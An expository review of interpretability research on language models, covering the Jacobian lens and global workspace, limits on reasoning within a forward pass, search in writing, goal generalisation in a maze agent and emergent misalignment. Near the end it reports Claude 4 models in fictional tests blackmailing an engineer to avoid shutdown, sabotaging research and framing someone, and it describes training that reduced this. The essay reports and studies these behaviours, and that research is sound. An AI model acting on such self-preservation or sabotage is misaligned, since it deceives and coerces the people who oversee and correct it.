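When a model plans a rhyme, it can use a general representation of the planned word, but the connection from that word to the rest of the line seems specific to the task. Two-step questions show a similar division. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

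The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, probably because the two names often occur together in text. The model was using a two-step inference and a memorised association at the same time, and both supported the same answer.

Neither route compares alternatives, so neither is search. But the model might use the same representation of Texas from the two-step route when a question is about the state's largest city or its neighbours. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this kind of sharing in Claude models from 2025. A small set of representations, each linked to a word, carries intermediate results in many kinds of reasoning. They call this set a global workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain's specialised processes share information through a small common store.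 They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens finds directions in a network's activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. A small change to the activation at one layer and position spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and the ones after it. A matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes these shifts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

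J = E[∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, z(t′) is the final activation at position t′, and E means the average. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the network's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the result and W converts it into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of words.

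The averaging matters because a representation can have different effects in different contexts. A representation of a spider might promote "eight" in a question about legs and "web" in a story. Over many unrelated passages, these effects tend to cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider". The logit lens, which omits J, finds many of the same words in late layers but mostly noise in earlier ones.

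Every token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector. There are more vectors than dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of the activations never explained more than 10 percent of their variation, so most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

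### Swapping one concept for another

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in readouts from the middle layers, even though the word is not in the prompt. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained and swapped the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, would end up with 1 and 5, and the rest of it would stay the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

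They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unspoken intermediate with another from the same category. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is also evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector already contains some of the answer "6", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

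Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and then split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the J-space fixed.

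The same kind of edit can change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." "Fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word thus affected the word before it, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for both forward and backward planning. But this is a single example, and the edit covered every position, so it does not show where the model stores the plan.

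To test how widely the model shares a representation, the researchers asked it different questions about the same subject. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

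A success rate of 40 to 53 percent is good evidence that different questions can draw on one representation, but not that they always do. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and they tended to fail where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, perhaps with lookup features like those Haiku uses to add, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that the lens misses.

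### Tasks that ignore the swap

If the model used the J-space for everything, these edits would disrupt all its behaviour. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks that depend on the same fact. In one experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage. In another, they changed the J-space's count of the characters in a line from a number in the forties to one in the sixties.

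| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
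| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | No change |

The results were similar across eight Spanish-style language tests and eleven passages with line breaks. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the language tasks, including those that did not use the name, so a probe could detect information that the model did not need for the task. In the line-break passages, the count was almost absent from the J-space unless a question required it.

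Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic. The model was trained on vast amounts of Spanish text, so it may have acquired dedicated machinery for writing fluent Spanish. A question about the first letter of a line's length is unusual enough to need a more flexible method. This is consistent with a network that contains both specialised rules and more general machinery.

Predicting which tasks belong in which group is harder. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot do this for an arbitrary task, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. That definition would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of automaticity, such as how often a task appeared in training.

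A further experiment suggests that withholding an obvious answer requires a representation that giving it does not. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which a passage implies France without naming it. The model had to name that country in one version of the task and a different country in the other. Removing the "France" vector in early workspace layers hardly affected the first version, but in the second it made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often.

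### What fails without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to remove the whole J-space. They deleted the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the intact model was likely to output next. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen kinds of task.

Even with the heaviest version of this ablation, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on seven other tasks: decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, writing sonnets and answering multi-step questions. Accuracy on the multi-step questions dropped almost to zero.

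The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems. The model's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

In ordinary text, most predictions stayed the same. Where they changed, the model's output was usually still fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

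The pattern supports a role in reasoning, but "reasoning" may not best describe the difference between the two groups. In all five tasks that survived, the model chooses from given options, applies a label or copies words from a passage. In the seven that failed, it has to produce something new. Lens vectors are directions that promote future words, so deleting them might make it harder for the model to prepare an answer even when no long inference is necessary. The trivia result fits poorly with Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space.

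The ablation removed whichever vectors were most active, so it might delete the vector for "spider" in one task and one for a planned rhyme in another. The damage to ciphers, translation and poetry therefore does not establish that one component serves them all. These tasks all depend on intermediate results in the same format, but the circuits that produce and use those results could still differ from task to task.

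In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues silenced the same attention heads each time. These were the 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers that copy lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. The model's rate of correctly reporting a concept injected into its activations fell from 54 percent of trials to 9 percent. Silencing random heads did not have this effect. Silencing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions. This is better evidence of shared machinery, although it concerns moving concepts between positions. The researchers also measured the effect on descriptions of experience, but testing whether silencing these heads disrupts reasoning on unrelated subjects would be more telling.

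### Replications and criticism

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, reproduced the core claims of Anthropic's global workspace paper on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure.

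Nanda also explains why training might produce such a space. A model processing "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" before it has determined which fact it will need. If many circuits can produce the concept of basketball and many others can use it, they can all share a single direction for the concept instead of each pair learning its own code. A concept that only one circuit uses doesn't need a common format. This argument resembles the compression argument for search, but it predicts shared representations rather than a shared procedure.

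The replication left some doubt about the two-step questions. A model could answer "the capital of the country that makes champagne" by adding a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" would then be about equally effective, as they were for some prompts in Qwen. Nanda still considers this explanation unlikely overall, because the swaps worked at different depths in Claude.

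There is less evidence from smaller models. In *J-Space*, David Louapre (2026) applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. Louapre did not do a swap on this model, so it is unclear whether the model uses the concept.

The strongest criticism concerns the comparison with consciousness. Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the lens is designed to find whatever a model can report, so showing that what it finds is reportable proves little. Hoel also objects to how Gurnee and colleagues separate the workspace from the final layers, which mostly represent the next word. They admit that they drew this boundary partly after seeing the results.

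In Sonnet 4.5, comparing lens vectors across layers shows three distinct blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Hoel points to an early analysis of open models in which this pattern is missing or much less clear. If that analysis holds up, it would weaken the claim that language models generally have a workspace confined to particular layers.

These objections weaken the claims about reasoning less. The way the lens is built guarantees some link between the "spider" vector and the word "spider", but it doesn't guarantee that the vector will change the number of legs in an answer. The swaps also don't require sharp boundaries between layers. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

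The lens may still exaggerate how special the J-space is. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours coherent features, which are directions along which small changes tend to persist and grow through the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward steps amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some of this difference could come from how the lens selects its vectors.

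Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, are much more favourable than Hoel and call the finding a landmark. In an early draft, though, they noted that it lacked evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other. They could see this change without the lens, and it began at about the depth where they had used the lens to locate the start of the workspace.

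### A common format without a common planner

None of this requires search. Suppose one rule in a network maps "spins webs" to "spider" and another maps "spider" and "legs" to 8. If both rules use the same representation of a spider, the network can chain them, and replacing that representation with the one for "ant" will change the second rule's output. The network never has to generate two possible answers and compare them. Nanda makes the related point that the method identifies the variables a model stores but not the algorithm that computes them.

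The findings count against the view that each rule works only within its own small context. With a common format, a rule learned in one setting can act on a result from another, including in combinations that never occurred in training. The format can therefore apply very widely even if every circuit that reads it is narrow. This is less general than a planner that accepts any goal, but it would let a collection of heuristics do more than they could in isolation.

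*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a way to tell how much of the computation the reading circuits do. For example, suppose one part of a network stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When someone asks where the football is, the second part might receive the holder's name and look up the location, or it might receive the finished answer and pass it on. Cutting the connection breaks the network in both cases, so He and Wu instead replaced the message with one from another input, chosen so that the two accounts predicted different answers. In a small language model built for the test, 97 percent of the answers matched the lookup account.

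By this standard, ablating the J-space is weak evidence about where the reasoning happens. The country swap is stronger evidence, because the same edit leads to Beijing, Chinese or Asia depending on the question. The edit can't be supplying one finished answer, so other circuits must combine the country with the question, though they may do so with no more than a lookup.

A planner would also need to represent how concepts relate, because a plan must distinguish "the model deceives the user" from "the user deceives the model," which involve the same concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space represents who does what to whom, using sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Probes given the full activations from the end of the sentence identified the roles with about 98 percent accuracy in three open models. Given only the J-space,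 they reached 57 to 59 percent, no better than with a random set of directions of the same size.

The result has weaknesses. Even the probes on full activations failed at the end of the sentence when tested on a pair of people they had not been trained on, so they may not have learned a general representation of roles. Deleting the J-space at the person's own token reduced the largest Gemma model's accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 percent, but the researchers found no damage specific to roles in the other two models. Swapping one person for another barely changed any model's output. Nanda had reproduced the main findings on one of these models, a Qwen model, but Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer, while Gurnee and colleagues edited a band of layers.

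If the structure of a plan lies outside the J-space, words such as "fight" or "switch" may only label choices that other circuits compute. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and to change it if the outcome had made it sad. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the J-space, and swapping the strategies reversed the choice. The strategy therefore controlled the action. But a rule linking "happy" to "repeat" would be enough to select it, and the researchers did not look for evidence that the model had evaluated the rejected strategy.

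The J-space also seems too small for a broad search. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, but many represent aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained in the workspace at any time, with one or two in a single layer. It also struggled to solve a multi-step sum silently while keeping another concept active. A search that kept its candidates in this format could compare only a few at once. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, also notes that the evidence covers only a single forward pass.

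## How far models search without writing, and how far in writing

A language model can reason within a single forward pass or in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. The J-space results suggest that reasoning within a forward pass is limited, since only a few concepts stay active at once. The number of layers also limits it, and researchers have derived this limit from the transformer's design and measured it in models' answers.

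### Why a single pass runs out of steps

Suppose two arms lead away from a starting node S. One runs through A, C, E and G, and the other through B, D, F and H. A model receives the eight connections in random order and has to name the first node on the way from S to G. It can trace back from G to E, from E to C and from C to A. These three look-ups have to happen in order, because the model can't look for the node before E until it has found E. If each layer performs one look-up, the task needs three layers. With 30 nodes on each arm, it would need 29.

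A faster method works on all the nodes at once. The network first stores, at each node, the node before it. Each round then extends every record by copying the one stored at the node it reaches back to. The record at G reaches back 2 steps after the first round, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, so five rounds are enough for the 30-node arm.

Theory supports both parts of this account. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives good reason to think that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly decide, for graphs of every size, whether two nodes are connected. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can do this if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, as in the doubling method. Widening the layers is very unlikely to be a practical substitute for adding more.

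Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit. They count the longest chain of elementary operations between one written token and the next, where an operation takes at most two numbers, so that adding up four numbers takes two steps. For Gemma 3 27B the chain is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

operations long, where T is the number of tokens in the text. That comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the text's length adds only 20. The figure is an upper bound, and a single look-up in a graph may use up many of these operations.

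Writing lifts the limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. In the example, the model can write "G, E, C, A" with one look-up per token, however long the arm is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that such proofs show what a transformer could compute, and training may not produce one that does.

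### The constant-time argument

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the much stronger claim that a system taking constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can settle every such question in finite time, yet a language model answers the hard ones as quickly as the easy ones.

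The argument proves that the model will get some of these questions wrong, but the model could still be searching. A chess program with one second per move also takes constant time, and it spends that second searching. A time limit restricts how far a system can search, but it still allows a search a few steps deep, or a deeper one that follows many branches in parallel.

Kambhampati and colleagues also anticipated the objection that models can write out their reasoning, and answered that doing so changes the nature of the original prompt or training. They can thus keep their claim about a single pass, but in most uses, current models draw on text they have already written.

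Their experiments were better evidence, at least about the models of 2024. Claude 3 Opus solved 59 percent of 600 block-stacking problems, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. That change makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but context-bound heuristics would fail in this way.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which places models in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, adds that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

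### What small transformers learn to do silently

Small transformers are simple enough that researchers can check whether a trained network uses its layers in this way. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network on trees of 16 nodes. Given a shuffled list of connections, the network had to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

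The first layer joins the two ends of each connection, and each later layer moves one level further up the tree from the goal, so the network can trace back five steps. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's attention head with the output that head gave on a different tree with the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before.

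On longer paths, the network also traces back from other nodes in the tree and stores the resulting path fragments at tokens no longer used for anything else, such as commas. Later layers join these fragments to the path from the goal. Disrupting the fragments had a large effect on paths of more than five steps but none on paths of up to four.

If this is still not enough, the network uses a heuristic that favours the current node's children, unless they are leaves, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. One small network therefore contains both look-ahead and a heuristic. The tracing itself is not search, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the network never has to choose between routes.

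Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which routes can split and rejoin. Their six-layer network learned something close to the doubling method. At each node it stored the set of nodes reachable from there, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones. This is closer to search, since the network works out where every branch leads and takes one that reaches the goal, though it is quite unlike a chess program that explores one line after another.

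Whether the network learned this method depended on its training data. Most random graphs can be solved by looking one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them had low accuracy when it had to look five steps ahead. A network trained on an even mixture of distances, up to 20 steps, was almost perfect. Another, trained on distances of up to 12, also solved 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues point out that its training never required it to merge the largest sets available.

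When Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and increased the size of the graphs, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. When they fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and enlarged the network, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but were no quicker to find the correct one. All of these networks are far smaller than a commercial language model, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

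Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested larger models on the task that Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers had failed, which was to find the right arm from a central node. They trained each model on arms of one length, so that it could not learn the method on short arms and extend it to long ones. A model passed if it did detectably better than chance.

An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch passed with arms of three nodes and failed with four. Adding layers did not help, so the obstacle was not a shortage of steps. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, both far larger, handled arms of five nodes after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, handled seven when the prompt included worked examples. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it, so its limit may be higher than seven.

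Models fine-tuned on arms of five nodes could handle arms of up to eight, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Evidently, models could carry out a longer trace than they could discover in training. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on arms longer than those in its training, 95 percent of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm, which also suggests that it started tracing back from the goal and stopped too soon.

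This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Gradient descent can teach a model to search without writing by building on easy cases, as it did for Saparov and colleagues, but it rarely succeeds when training rewards only complete solutions. Ordinary training data contains problems of every length, so the limit of five may not apply to skills that come up constantly in training.

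### Answers from large models with no chain of thought

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) measured how many facts a model can chain together if it has to answer immediately. A typical two-step question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37 and then name the winner for 1937. A three-step question might also ask for the day of the month on which the winner was born.

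Earlier tests of this kind allowed shortcuts, because a model may have seen the first and last items together in its training data. Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5 percent. Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
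|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt used the prompt to discourage reasoning and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Newer models tended to do better, although Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

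Filler adds no layers, so it cannot lengthen the chain of steps in a forward pass. It does give the model more positions to work in parallel, and models seem much better at parallel steps than at sequential ones. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number. Its accuracy was 7.3 percent when asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires one more look-up after the addition. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 percent with the extra look-up.

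Recall is part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75 percent of four-step questions. How the model learned a fact also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could not silently combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but sometimes succeeded when one fact was real.

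These questions measure how many look-ups a model can chain in one forward pass. That number limits any search that uses the same steps, but it doesn't show that the model searches, because none of the questions requires it to compare alternatives.

The newest models may have moved these limits. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described a design that sends activations through some of the same layers more than once, much as the Sokoban agent does. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as Raschka, a machine-learning writer, explains, but so does adding ordinary layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

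Even so, *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the model as much better than its predecessor at tasks done without a chain of thought. If both accounts are right, models are making better use of roughly the same number of steps, and the best of them would already score higher than Greenblatt's results from the start of the year.

A network that passed its internal state from each token to the next without turning it into words would be a bigger change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that its longest chain of hidden steps would grow in proportion to the length of the text. The distinction between silent and written search would then largely disappear.

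### Search in writing

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, the models solved arms of 20 nodes, the longest tested, after 20 training updates. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that one layer is enough in theory, by constructing a one-layer transformer that writes the path from the goal up to the root and then rewrites it from root to goal.

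Tracing back along an arm is easy because it involves no wrong turns. Saparov and colleagues tested a written search that does involve them. Depth-first search follows one route to a dead end, returns to the last node with an unexplored connection, and tries that connection instead. They trained a three-layer transformer to write the next node, given a graph and a partial record of such a search. It learned to do this at every graph size they tried, without needing more layers for larger graphs. Larger graphs still took more training, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

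In both experiments, the researchers supplied the procedure. The results show that transformers can search in writing, but not how often a reasoning model explores and backtracks without being told to.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary models use their written steps to compute the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to test how early the final answer could be read from models' activations as they wrote out their reasoning. On questions that depend on knowledge or meaning, a rough version of the answer was sometimes present near the start. On tasks that must be solved step by step, such as finding whether a count is odd or even, the probes' accuracy stayed close to chance until near the end. A failed probe is weak evidence, but this is the result we would expect if the model computed the solution as it wrote, with no hidden plan of the whole.

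Search also requires evaluation, and the older evidence on this is unfavourable. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, its results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using the model to suggest plans and a separate, reliable program to test them. This combination is a search because it generates candidates and chooses among them by their test results, even if the model's suggestions are pure association.

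### Open problems and reliable checking

GPT-4 had trouble with colourings, but OpenAI reports that a later model, Astra, has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Astra could not have recalled those solutions from its training data, because nobody had found them before.

One possible reason for the difference is that software can check a mathematical proof. If the software finds the step where an argument fails, a model that makes many attempts can discard the bad ones. When GPT-4 criticised its own colourings, it had no outside check, and its criticisms were poor.

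Newer models may also be better judges of their own work. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same problems with and without a reliable checker. Without a checker, as with a research report, a model that judges badly might settle for its first attempt even if it could produce a better one.

Even the solution to an open problem does not reveal what happens inside a forward pass, as depth-first search on the two-armed graph shows. Suppose that whenever the current node leads to one the model hasn't written yet, the model writes that node, and otherwise it goes back to the node it came from. Starting at S and looking for G, it might write S, B, D, F, H, reach a dead end, return to S and then write A, C, E, G.

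Each step is a heuristic because the rule uses only the current node and the record so far, but the text as a whole is a search. The search follows one route, abandons it because it ends without reaching G, and then follows the other. The same rule would find any reachable goal in any finite graph, including one whose nodes stand for lines of a proof or stages of a project.

A system can therefore search across many domains by writing out its steps, even if a bag of heuristics produces every step. Better heuristics would speed up the search by directing it to promising branches first, while unreliable ones would make it miss solutions. If someone erased the record of visited nodes, the model could go down the same dead end repeatedly, even though the network itself had not changed.

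## Whether goals learned in training stay in their context

A model can search in writing for a way to reach any goal stated in the text. Training can also give it goals that nobody wrote down, and shard theory predicts that these become active only in situations like those in which reward formed them. Researchers test this by training a disposition in one setting and measuring how widely it appears in others. An early test used a small network that solves mazes.

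### A maze agent pulled in two directions

In 2023 Turner and colleagues examined a network trained with rewards to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses each step. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward. The designers made the task ambiguous deliberately, so that an agent might confuse the two goals.

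In training, the agent reached the cheese in nearly every maze. When the cheese could lie anywhere, the agent succeeded about 69 percent of the time. Turner and colleagues found that its choices depended partly on how many steps away the cheese was and, when the number of steps was the same, also on the straight-line distance. Straight-line distance would not affect the choices of an agent planning the shortest route to a fixed goal, since it has to walk around the walls.

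One channel in the network appeared to encode the cheese's position. Turner and colleagues could edit this channel to send the mouse towards squares they had chosen. Several other channels were closely correlated with it, and editing different channels had different effects. Turner and colleagues suggested that these channels were subshards of a cheese shard.

The pull towards the top-right corner was harder to describe because the network often steered towards a point well below it. This means the network was not simply aiming for the corner.

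In a follow-up, a researcher tested whether cheese influences the agent only when it is nearby. With all the walls and the cheese removed, the agent clearly headed for the top right only when it was near one of the other edges or corners. In the middle of the maze, it had no clear preference. Wherever cheese was added, it changed the agent's direction sharply nearby and hardly at all farther away.

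The researcher also trained probes to detect whether the maze contained any cheese. In most layers, the probes were perfectly accurate for every combination of mouse and cheese positions, although the researcher had expected them to do worse when the mouse was far from the cheese. The network therefore carries information about distant cheese that has little effect on its behaviour. In the later layers, the difference between activations with and without cheese grew as the mouse came closer to the cheese.

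These results fit the claim that an agent has several goals, each strongest in certain contexts. But an agent with one fixed objective that values both the cheese and the corner would also detour to nearby cheese. The effect of straight-line distance is evidence against this explanation, though an agent that estimated walking distance poorly could show the same effect. The empty mazes are weak evidence about ordinary behaviour because mazes without walls are so unlike those in training.

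The type of network may matter too. Turner thought this one was poorly suited to representing a search, though it had enough capacity, since a version with a quarter of the channels learned the training task equally well. A reader proposed giving the same task to DreamerV3, which also learns a world model. The reader offered even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes, which Turner would have found somewhat surprising. Since both agents would receive the same rewards, the comparison would help show whether the split between goals comes from the rewards or from the design of the network.

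Turner and colleagues also examined agents trained with cheese in corner regions of different sizes. Nearby cheese attracted all of them. Even an agent trained with cheese across a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner. That region covers the whole of many mazes, so the tendency to go to the corner can evidently survive training in which it is often wrong.

### Narrow training with broad effects

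Behaviour that a language model learns in a narrow context sometimes spreads to other contexts. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a series of 2025 studies in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset made it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Many of the datasets contained openly bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Others looked harmless, such as sets of biographical facts that were each innocuous on their own.

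The broader effect suggests that training changed something the model uses in many situations, whereas a simple reading of shard theory would predict a model that writes insecure code when asked for a program and otherwise behaves as before. One candidate for what changed is the model's representation of the character it is playing. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned that someone who hides security holes in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways. Making that character more likely would fit the new data and also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

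This explanation is compatible with shard theory, which defines a context by a circuit's inputs. If a circuit responds to a representation of the assistant's character, and that representation is present in every conversation, the circuit will influence every conversation. But the explanation makes the theory harder to use, since people can't tell from the training data alone which situations the network will treat as similar.

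### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, and the good behaviour it taught did not fully carry over to the tests, where the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

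In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations far from its safety training, the model falls back on what it learned from stories about how AI systems behave.

Researchers tried to fix the problem by training Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

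| Additional training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

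The researchers got Claude to discuss values by giving it extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instructions before training. The AI refused to do anything wrong in both versions, so the drop from 15 to 3 percent came from what it wrote about the decision. Hidden reasoning was switched off, so the discussions were part of the visible response.

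The advice data looks much less like the tests. In it, a user describes a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma itself. Training on these conversations worked as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much data from dilemmas similar to those in the tests.

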